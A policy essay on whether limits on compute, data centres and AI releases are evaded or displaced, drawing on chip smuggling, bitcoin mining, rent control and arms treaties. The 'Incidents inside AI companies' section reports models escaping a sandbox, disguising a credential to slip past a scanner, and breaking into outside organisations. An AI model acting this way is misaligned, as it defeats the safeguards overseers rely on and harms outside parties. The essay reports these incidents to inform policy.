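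A broader rule that took effect on 19 November requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies these countries as having a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

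Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that identifies where their servers are. CNAS had recommended location checks in June 2025. It is too early to tell whether any of these measures has reduced smuggling.

Licensing could affect the black market more than policing does. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 880,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in 2024 and 2025. If the approved chips reached China, many buyers would have less reason to pay a smuggler, and evasion would fall because the government had allowed much of the trade it once tried to prevent.

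### Why an embargo may leak more than a domestic cap

Smugglers need to hide a restricted chip only until it enters China. Reselling it there is not a crime under Chinese law, so sellers can advertise online and talk to reporters. An American company that broke an American cap would have to hide its extra chips for as long as it used them, and the government could search its buildings, examine its accounts and question its staff.

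The embargo also does not limit production. Manufacturers can sell unlimited numbers of chips in most of the world, so a smuggler needs only a cooperative buyer in a country where the purchase is lawful. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the global stock. A worldwide cap that tracked every chip from the factory would leave smugglers fewer places to buy. Under a cap in one country, smugglers could still buy chips abroad, but they would have to deliver the chips to users whose own government wanted to find them.

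For both reasons, the share of China's compute that came from smuggling is probably higher than the share that would be illegal under a well-enforced domestic cap. But the smuggling figures don't measure hidden research on a company's own declared chips, which would not show up in customs records or resale prices.

The motive to evade a cap might also be stronger than the motive to smuggle chips into China, where buyers paid up to about twice the normal price for a chip. If a cap held research far below the level a leading developer wanted, the developer could value the use of one more chip at many times its rental cost.

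An international cap would most resemble the embargo if a government signed the agreement but did not enforce it at home. Chips could then enter that country secretly and run there without interference, as they have in China.

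## Activity that moves elsewhere, and supply that shrinks or changes

Unlike smugglers, who have to hide what they do, a company that moves an activity to where a limit does not apply can do it openly. Hiring more inspectors would not help in that case, because the problem is what the rule covers.

Displacement can be expressed as a percentage of the domestic reduction a cap causes. If a cap cuts computing in one country by 100 units and causes an increase of 60 units elsewhere, displacement is 60% and the world total falls by 40. Only increases that the cap caused should count. If computing abroad would have grown by 50 units anyway, a rise of 60 means only 10 units moved.

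An activity can move to other actors as well as other places. For example, if a limit applies only to the largest AI companies, their researchers may move to smaller ones. Developers can also switch inputs. If they cannot get more of the chips that a rule covers, they may spend more on improving their algorithms or buy a type of chip that it does not cover.

How much displacement matters depends on where the harm occurs. A data centre that moves to another state stops straining the first state's electricity grid, so a limit meant to protect that grid has worked. A dangerous AI model could do the same damage wherever its developer trained it.

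### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest precedent for a limit on computing is China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021. Miners use specialised machines to compete at guessing a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. The network's total computing power, or hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

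The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share from data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners that combine their computing power and split the rewards.

| Share of world bitcoin mining | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

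China had lost much of its lead in bitcoin mining before the ban (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). So some of the later growth in other countries would probably have happened without the ban.

Changes in share also exaggerate how much mining moved. If China's 46% had vanished and mining elsewhere had stayed the same, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to 31%, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 15%. Absolute figures are better evidence. American mining grew from about 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

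China's ban stopped a lot of mining at first. World hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). If China still had its April share of mining when the ban began, and mining elsewhere stayed the same, about five-sixths of China's machines must have stopped. But world hashrate had almost recovered by the end of the year and reached a new high in February 2022.

Mining also seemed to return to China suddenly. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) noted that China's reported share of Bitcoin mining fell from 34.3% in June 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3% in September. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month.

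More likely, some Chinese miners never stopped. The pools inferred a miner's location from its network address, which a miner can disguise by routing the connection through another country. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners did this just after the ban, then felt safe enough to use intermediaries inside China, which are faster and so lose them fewer rewards.

Germany and Ireland together appeared to have about 9% of the world's mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. If Chinese miners also routed their connections through the United States, the American figures are too high. The sample was also incomplete, since the original pools covered only about 37% of the network. World hashrate doesn't depend on miners' reported locations, so the fall in June and the later recovery are much more certain than the national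 shares.

The ban led some Bitcoin miners to leave China and others to operate covertly. China's share of mining in January 2022 was equivalent to about 40 EH/s, close to its level in June 2021, when machines were already shutting down. Covert miners used off-grid electricity and spread their machines across many small sites.

Relocation may also have made mining more polluting. In the rainy season of 2020, up to 61% of China's mining took place in Sichuan, where hydropower was cheap. The Cambridge centre cites research by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint.

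Mining in Kazakhstan peaked in October 2021, then fell after power cuts and an internet shutdown. The government also raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. A destination may impose its own limits once enough activity moves there.

Bitcoin mining moves unusually easily. The network issues a roughly fixed number of coins a day however many machines compete for them, so when Chinese miners switched off, miners elsewhere earned more for the same work. A national cap on AI would have a similar but weaker effect, because if American companies bought fewer chips, chips would become cheaper for everyone else. Mining machines also work almost independently, whereas an AI developer's chips must work together. The developer would therefore find it harder to divide its work among small hidden sites, but could still build or rent a large site in another country.

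### Rent control and the supply of housing

A limit can also change what suppliers offer without anything leaving the area. In San Francisco, for example, landlords lawfully took housing off the rent-controlled market (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019, *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*).

The city introduced rent control in 1979 but exempted newer buildings and owner-occupied buildings with four or fewer apartments. In 1994 residents narrowly voted to end the exemption for small buildings, but only for those built before 1980. This let the researchers compare tenants and landlords of newly controlled buildings with those of similar small buildings from the 1980s, which stayed exempt. They followed tenants through address histories and buildings through city property records.

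Tenants gained from the change. Five to ten years later, about 18% of tenants in the comparison group still lived at their 1994 address. The share was 3.5 percentage points, or almost a fifth, higher among protected tenants. Protected tenants were also more likely to still live in San Francisco.

Landlords responded by converting apartments into homes for sale or replacing old buildings with new ones that the law did not control. The number of renters in the affected buildings fell by 15% compared with the early 1990s, and the number living under rent control fell by 25%. More owner-occupiers moved in, so the estimated fall in total residents was only about 6% and not statistically significant. The new residents tended to have higher incomes.

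The 15% applies only to the affected buildings, so the effect on citywide rents is harder to establish. In their January 2018 working paper, Diamond and colleagues estimated that the loss of rental housing had raised rents across San Francisco by 5.1%. They derived this figure from a model of how people choose neighbourhoods, without a comparison city where the law had stayed the same. In the 2019 version, they say only that the change "likely" drove up rents.

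In the same model, protected tenants gained $2.9 billion and tenants lost the same amount through higher rents, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Future residents bore 42% of that loss. On these estimates, rent control mostly transferred money from other tenants, including newcomers, to protected ones.

A cap on research compute would not hold down the price of chips, so it would not drive them off the market in this way. But it would reward companies for moving chips into any category the cap left out. If a company under the AI Futures Project's plan gave its researchers' work to a subsidiary and counted it as a customer, it would be like a landlord turning rent-controlled apartments into condominiums, because the chips would stay where they were but no longer count towards the limit.

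### Chips rented abroad and chips made in China

Some Chinese developers moved their computing abroad by renting American chips there, without bringing any hardware into China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing the training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.

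This kind of rental was generally lawful until the interim rule of November 2026, and better customs inspections would not have stopped it. Estimates of the chips inside China therefore understate the computing power Chinese developers could use.

Renting damages the controls less than smuggling does in one respect. A smuggled chip stays in China for its whole working life, but a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer when the rules change. The United States can also pressure the data centre's owner by withholding future chips.

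Chinese companies can also replace American chips with domestic ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and argued that the controls had strengthened its Chinese competitors. Nvidia would profit from looser controls, but one would expect its share to fall when a government restricts sales of its best products.

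It is harder to say how much Chinese chipmaking the controls caused. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. In May 2024 it added a third phase worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The controls gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to use domestic chips, but the state already wanted an independent industry. It restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip even when the United States was willing to allow sales.

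China's domestic production was still a limited substitute for imported AI chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment helped keep output low. A cap on AI would need similar control over the whole supply chain, or a country outside the cap could eventually replace the chips it could no longer buy.

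### Data-centre limits in New York and Texas

On 14 July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide pause on large data centres in the United States. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing incomplete permit applications for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists exemptions for data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Officials expect the pause to last about a year, but the order sets no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

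Many people predicted that New York's data centre moratorium would drive projects out of the state. In *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026), a lawyer at King & Spalding said that developers who wanted to start building within two or three years would choose other states. He also thought some might shrink their plans to 49 megawatts to avoid the moratorium, just as New York property developers keep buildings to 99 apartments to avoid a wage requirement. The head of the climate-risk company Arbol also expected data centres to move to states with more favourable rules (Higgins, *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*).

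These are forecasts, and by early December no one appears to have measured any relocation from New York. Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* (2026) reported on 4 December that Stream Data Centers, a large developer, still wanted to develop a 500-megawatt site in the west of the state.

A few months is too short to settle the question, since data-centre deals take years. Better evidence of relocation would be a named project that its developer cancelled in New York and built elsewhere, or growth in neighbouring states beyond what developers had planned before July. An announcement in another state would not be enough, because the developer might have planned both sites from the start. A sudden rise in applications for 49-megawatt sites would be a sign of avoidance rather than relocation.

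New York also had little data centre capacity to lose compared with the largest markets. Getlen, citing the research company Cleanview, reports that the state had 205 megawatts of operating data centres, compared with about 7,000 in Texas and 17,400 in Virginia. It had another 9,800 megawatts planned, about 7% of the total planned in the three states.

Companies that can build in Virginia have less reason to fight or evade a limit in New York, which may explain why the industry accepted the pause fairly calmly. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred Hochul's order to a stricter bill the legislature had passed.

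Texas introduced its own restrictions within three weeks. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the state resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but that as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections.

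Developers had lawful ways to avoid the Texas pause without leaving the state. About 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's region, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that the order might not cover projects there, or projects that generated all their own power. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without an ERCOT connection. A data centre running on its own gas generators would relieve the grid but could worsen nearby air pollution, which was already one of the local objections to such projects.

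Some construction permits went through despite the September order, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. After campaigners noticed, the environmental agency suspended the permits and switched from electronic filing to paper. Unlike building outside ERCOT's region, this was an enforcement failure, which the agency could correct without a new rule.

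Texas's grid-connection figures are a poor guide to relocation. In August the queue held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the Texas grid's record demand. By September ERCOT, the grid operator, had excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first planning study. The chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the requested load would never arrive. A developer who now withdraws a request may have moved the project or may never have seriously planned to build it.

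Each new restriction on data centres leaves fewer places for a project to go, although developers could still build abroad. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist Allison Schrager argues that state control over data centres is largely an illusion, because if one state does not build them, another will. This was plausible when New York acted alone, but WXXI News reported in October that at least 15 other states were considering a ban or pause. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that, of more than 90 projects planned in the state, over a quarter had stopped or faced delays after local opposition.

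### Did scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

The most disputed example of limits on chips shifting effort to another input is DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company trained on Nvidia's weakened H800 chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $6 million, far below what many people thought such a model required. Some commentators concluded that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently.

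Some technical evidence supports this. Because the H800's connections were slow, DeepSeek's engineers reserved about 15% of each chip's processing units to manage communication. But V3 also saved computation by using only a small part of the model for each piece of text, a method that Google researchers described in 2017, before these controls existed.

Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 resulted mainly from a general fall in costs. The software developer Simon Willison quotes him as calling the model "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. He judged V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older, including his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

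At that rate, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less after seven to ten months. Amodei disclosed only that Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Sonnet cost $20 million, the trend implies a cost of $6 million to $9 million for an equal model, and DeepSeek's reported cost was about what the trend implies. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the range is $9 million to $13 million, and DeepSeek did better than the trend unless its model was weaker.

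Amodei thought DeepSeek's model was weaker than Sonnet, especially at coding. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, objects that he compared it with a later and better version of Sonnet. If so, DeepSeek had matched the original Sonnet at a lower price than his argument suggests. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that he had also ignored R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model that learned to reason largely by trial and error, and wondered whether the leading American companies already knew how to train a model this way.

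Neither side's figures were neutral. Amodei ran a competitor and supported export controls, and DeepSeek's $6 million cost figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is good evidence that the controls restricted DeepSeek, but it does not show that the company would have been less inventive with more chips.

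The general trend probably accounts for most of the compute saving, while scarcity influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. American companies also had good reason to save compute, since it let them train better models with the same chips. If developers with fewer chips kept improving their efficiency faster than developers with plenty, that would be evidence that scarcity itself speeds up progress.

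For a compute cap, the rate at which training requirements fall matters more than the cause. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell fourfold each year, a developer held to a fixed amount of compute could after two years train a model that would have needed 16 times as much at the start. A cap would slow this progress if it left too little compute for the experiments behind new algorithms. Otherwise, the limit would have to fall over time to keep the same level of ability out of reach.

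## Bans on using or releasing AI systems

A cap on computing power does not affect existing models, so a government might also want to stop people from using a model or stop its developer from releasing it. A ban on use has to be obeyed by thousands or millions of people, each of whom can evade it with little effort and little risk of being caught. A ban on release binds only a few companies, and they could hardly break it in secret, because customers have to know about a product to use it. But unless the ban also covers internal deployment, the company can keep using the model itself.

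### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train the system. OpenAI then cut off visitors from Italy. Because the order applied to OpenAI and not to its users, Italians who got round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, were not breaking it. The authority lifted the order in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its concerns.

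Within three weeks of the announcement, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the effect on programmers. They followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France. They reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

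That figure comes from a single measure, the chance that a programmer published a packaged version of software on a given day. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance was about 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. The same programmers showed no statistically significant change on three broader measures of activity. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no statistically significant change on any measure.

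The two economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*.

| | April 2023 paper | June 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measures | Publishing a packaged version of software | Any productive activity in a day; share of proposed changes that project owners accepted |
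| Period after the ban | Two business days, then the next three | Four business days |
| Main result | Releases down by about half for two days, among programmers with an affiliation | No clear overall change in output; less experienced programmers did more and better work |
| Circumvention | A main finding | "Tentative evidence" in an appendix |

In the second paper, less experienced programmers were those who had opened their GitHub accounts in 2017 or later. Their chance of doing any productive work on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from about 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The rise in accepted changes is the firmer result because it remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, while the rise in output was borderline. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, although they may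 have resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because the early 2023 version often gave wrong answers that they could not recognise. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They cannot rule out the simpler explanation that ChatGPT was a distraction. Other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, remained available, so their study measures the effect of losing one product rather than AI assistance in general.

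The claim that the ban halved output therefore no longer holds, and neither does the first paper's explanation that programmers lost two days finding a way round the ban. Both papers give the same figures on circumvention. The researchers used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than that estimate, on a Google scale where 100 is the busiest day in the period. The difference averaged 21 points over the week and had almost disappeared by the end.

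Use of the anonymity network Tor was weaker evidence of evasion. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by 9 to 10%, but the number using ordinary entry points hardly changed.

These figures show that some Italians quickly looked for a way around the block, but not how many succeeded. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and the researchers had no daily data on VPN use. Nobody can therefore say what share of Italian ChatGPT users kept using it as before, which we would need to know to judge the extent of evasion.

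Share prices suggest that the block had some effect. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) describes a working paper by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues, who found that shares in the Italian industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European shares during the ban. If every firm could easily have kept using ChatGPT, investors would have had little reason to sell. But 8.7% is a large difference to attribute to the loss of one chatbot for a month. Investors may also have feared further restrictions or reacted to unrelated news about the same firms.

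A VPN helped only because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT for everyone else. If the company had shut it down worldwide, users would have had nothing to connect to. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own hardware. Neither the developer nor a government can recall those copies.

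### Staff who break their employers' rules

Many employers restrict their staff's use of AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, but an employee with a phone can use a chatbot without either.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had used it in ways that broke company policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. KPMG sells advice on AI and so benefits from employers' worries, although academics led the research.

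The survey does not measure how many people defy an outright ban, because someone can break company policy by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot even if the company allows AI for other tasks. It also does not show how much the same people would have used AI without any rules, so a policy that half of users sometimes break might still prevent a great deal of use. People may also be reluctant to admit breaking rules, in which case the true share is higher.

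Hidden use at work may well be riskier than open use, as the fourth premise of the backfire argument requires. An employee who conceals that a chatbot wrote a report cannot ask a colleague to check it for chatbot errors. Staff without an approved tool may use a free public one that protects company data less. Providing an approved tool removes much of the reason to hide, just as legal sales of a restricted good take customers from smugglers.

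### Strong models that stay inside companies

Anthropic began using the first version of its Claude Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures Project blog.

The essay argues that such delays can make AI more dangerous. Suppose a company uses a model to do most of the research on its successor. If the model has harmful goals, it could build them into the successor, and by the time anyone decides whether to release the successor, it may be too late to correct those goals. Meanwhile, outside researchers and officials can study only older models, while a few people inside the company can use a much stronger one. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal deployment.

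How far a release delay puts the public behind depends on how quickly models improve. If a company finishes a better model every two months, a six-month delay leaves the public three models behind. If it finishes one a year, the same delay matters much less, because the public has the company's latest model for half of each year.

A company may lawfully keep a model in-house under a ban that covers only release, and it need not hide the model. It is complying if the ban is meant to stop criminals from using the model, but avoiding the ban if the aim is to prevent dangerous AI research. Either way, outsiders see less of the model than they would if thousands of customers used it every day and reported problems.

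A ban on releasing a model would also cut off the income from selling it, which pays for chips and staff, so a long ban might slow the company's research. But the company could use the chips it would have needed to serve that model to customers for research instead. The AI Futures Project's cap on research compute would do the opposite, reserving most of a company's compute for outside customers. A government that imposed both limits would have to make sure the company still had enough older models to sell.

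### Voluntary restraint and one government order

Nearly all the evidence on withheld models comes from voluntary decisions. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, and no law capped its compute or limited its release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. A company that holds a model back by choice can release it once the delay becomes too expensive. A legal limit on release would remove that option, giving the company a stronger reason to recover its investment by using the model internally.

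Some companies have slowed internal work too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November and had also delayed launching models internally. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January.

Researchers could spend the six-week delay finding more efficient methods, and the postponed training run would then produce a better model when it starts. This limits how much time the delay gains. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The forecast depends on many uncertain assumptions.

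The clearest exception to voluntary restraint came in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

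Users could not get around the June shutdown with a VPN, because it was worldwide. It went much further than the order required, since American users lost access too. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as release. But the order did not stop the company from developing new models.

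Customers could still turn to other models. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including some from other developers, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 to find these vulnerabilities could have used a model the order did not cover.

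### Incidents inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what can go wrong before a model is released. The company had let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. OpenAI had based the test on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its result.

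In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it needed them. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and earlier models had usually stopped when they met such a barrier. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

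A ban on release would not have prevented either incident, and outsiders know about them mainly because OpenAI decided to describe them. Participants in the public benchmark saw the model's post and learned that its method worked by using it in their own entries, but OpenAI explained how the model had got out of its sandbox.

Other incidents harmed outsiders directly. According to KTVU, the AI platform Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July that OpenAI later attributed to its own AI. Google disclosed in September, only after inquiries from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs, it found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Nobody knows how many similar incidents other companies have missed or kept secret. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development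 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### The case for limiting release anyway

Supporters of release limits can reply that the law could also cover internal use. Amodei would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He would also require them to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If they could report what they saw to a regulator, the regulator could still learn about models that the public could not use.

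Assessing a model before internal use would not be enough by itself. OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour that staff later saw, so monitoring has to continue while the model is in use. Voluntary commitments may also leave gaps. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests reversing the usual order once models can do nearly all AI research, so that a company would have to release a model before using it to build the next one.

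That order would give up the main benefit of withholding a model, which is preventing the public from misusing it. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Safeguards on a released model only reduce misuse. Fable 5's safeguards blocked the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time after an update, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

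*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear, because defenders also go without the model and society has less chance to prepare for later models' capabilities. It also concedes that release speeds up AI research elsewhere, since competitors can use the model in their own work or train on its output. Whether to limit release therefore depends on which danger is greater. A limit is well suited to a model that could help outsiders carry out cyberattacks, but does little about a model whose main danger is what it might do while building its successor.

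Withholding a model also protects the public only as long as nobody steals it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

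## Secret programmes under bans on weapons and research

Several governments have secretly worked on weapons they had promised by treaty not to build. People use these cases to support three different claims: that somebody cheated, that the ban made the forbidden activity more likely, and that the ban failed to reduce the total amount of activity. The third claim matters most for a cap.

Suppose ten countries would each build one arsenal if no treaty stopped them. Under a ban, eight build none, one builds its arsenal in secret, and one becomes so suspicious of the others that it secretly builds two. The ban has led one country to build more than it otherwise would have, but the total has still fallen from ten arsenals to three.

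### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it that April while starting a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons*. It continued for about 20 years after the signing.

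Outsiders got a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and moved production to Kazakhstan. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the offensive work to stop after the Soviet Union dissolved, and admitted the breach in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had kept the scale of the programme secret, but they lived in a police state that could punish them severely for talking.

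This programme dated from the 1920s, so the treaty did not create it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes it as so unproductive by the late 1960s that the military considered closing it. The government decided to expand it between 1969 and 1971, before signing the convention. Zilinskas largely credits the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce powerful new weapons. Ovchinnikov may mainly have wanted money for Soviet biology. He reportedly said that the Communist Party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

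Distrust of the United States also helped supporters of the Soviet programme. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and journalists watched the army destroy its stocks. Soviet officials who visited former American weapons laboratories in 1972 complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the Americans were continuing their programme in secret and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Inspections might have weakened that argument, but officials who wanted a larger programme had reason to ignore evidence that the American one had ended.

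The original documents remain classified, so this account relies heavily on interviews and inference. Soviet leaders knew a ban was coming when they made the decision, so the timing does not show whether the ban prompted it. They might have thought a secret arsenal would be more valuable once their rivals had disarmed, but the motives Zilinskas describes would have existed without a treaty.

The ban clearly made the programme more secret. Zilinskas explains that it was classified even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Very few military planners knew about it, which must have made the weapons harder to include in war plans, and a government cannot deter an enemy with weapons it denies having.

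Worldwide work on biological weapons probably increased after 1972, since the Soviet expansion was larger than the programme the United States had closed. This does not show that the treaty caused the increase. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union might have expanded anyway, and other countries could have built biological weapons openly.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bans all members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear facilities. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that Iraq could still run a secret weapons programme for a decade because inspectors checked only the materials and buildings that a country declared. Iraq did most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at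 Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre.

The programme came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Under the ceasefire of April 1991, inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. Iraq buried uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up and moved it between sites. According to FAS, guards held inspectors at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy carried the equipment out the back. Inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

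Inspectors also wiped surfaces and analysed the particles, which helped show what Iraq had been doing. By early 1994 they had destroyed or removed the weapons-usable material and specialised equipment. Iraq disclosed much more in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left the country and seemed likely to reveal what he knew.

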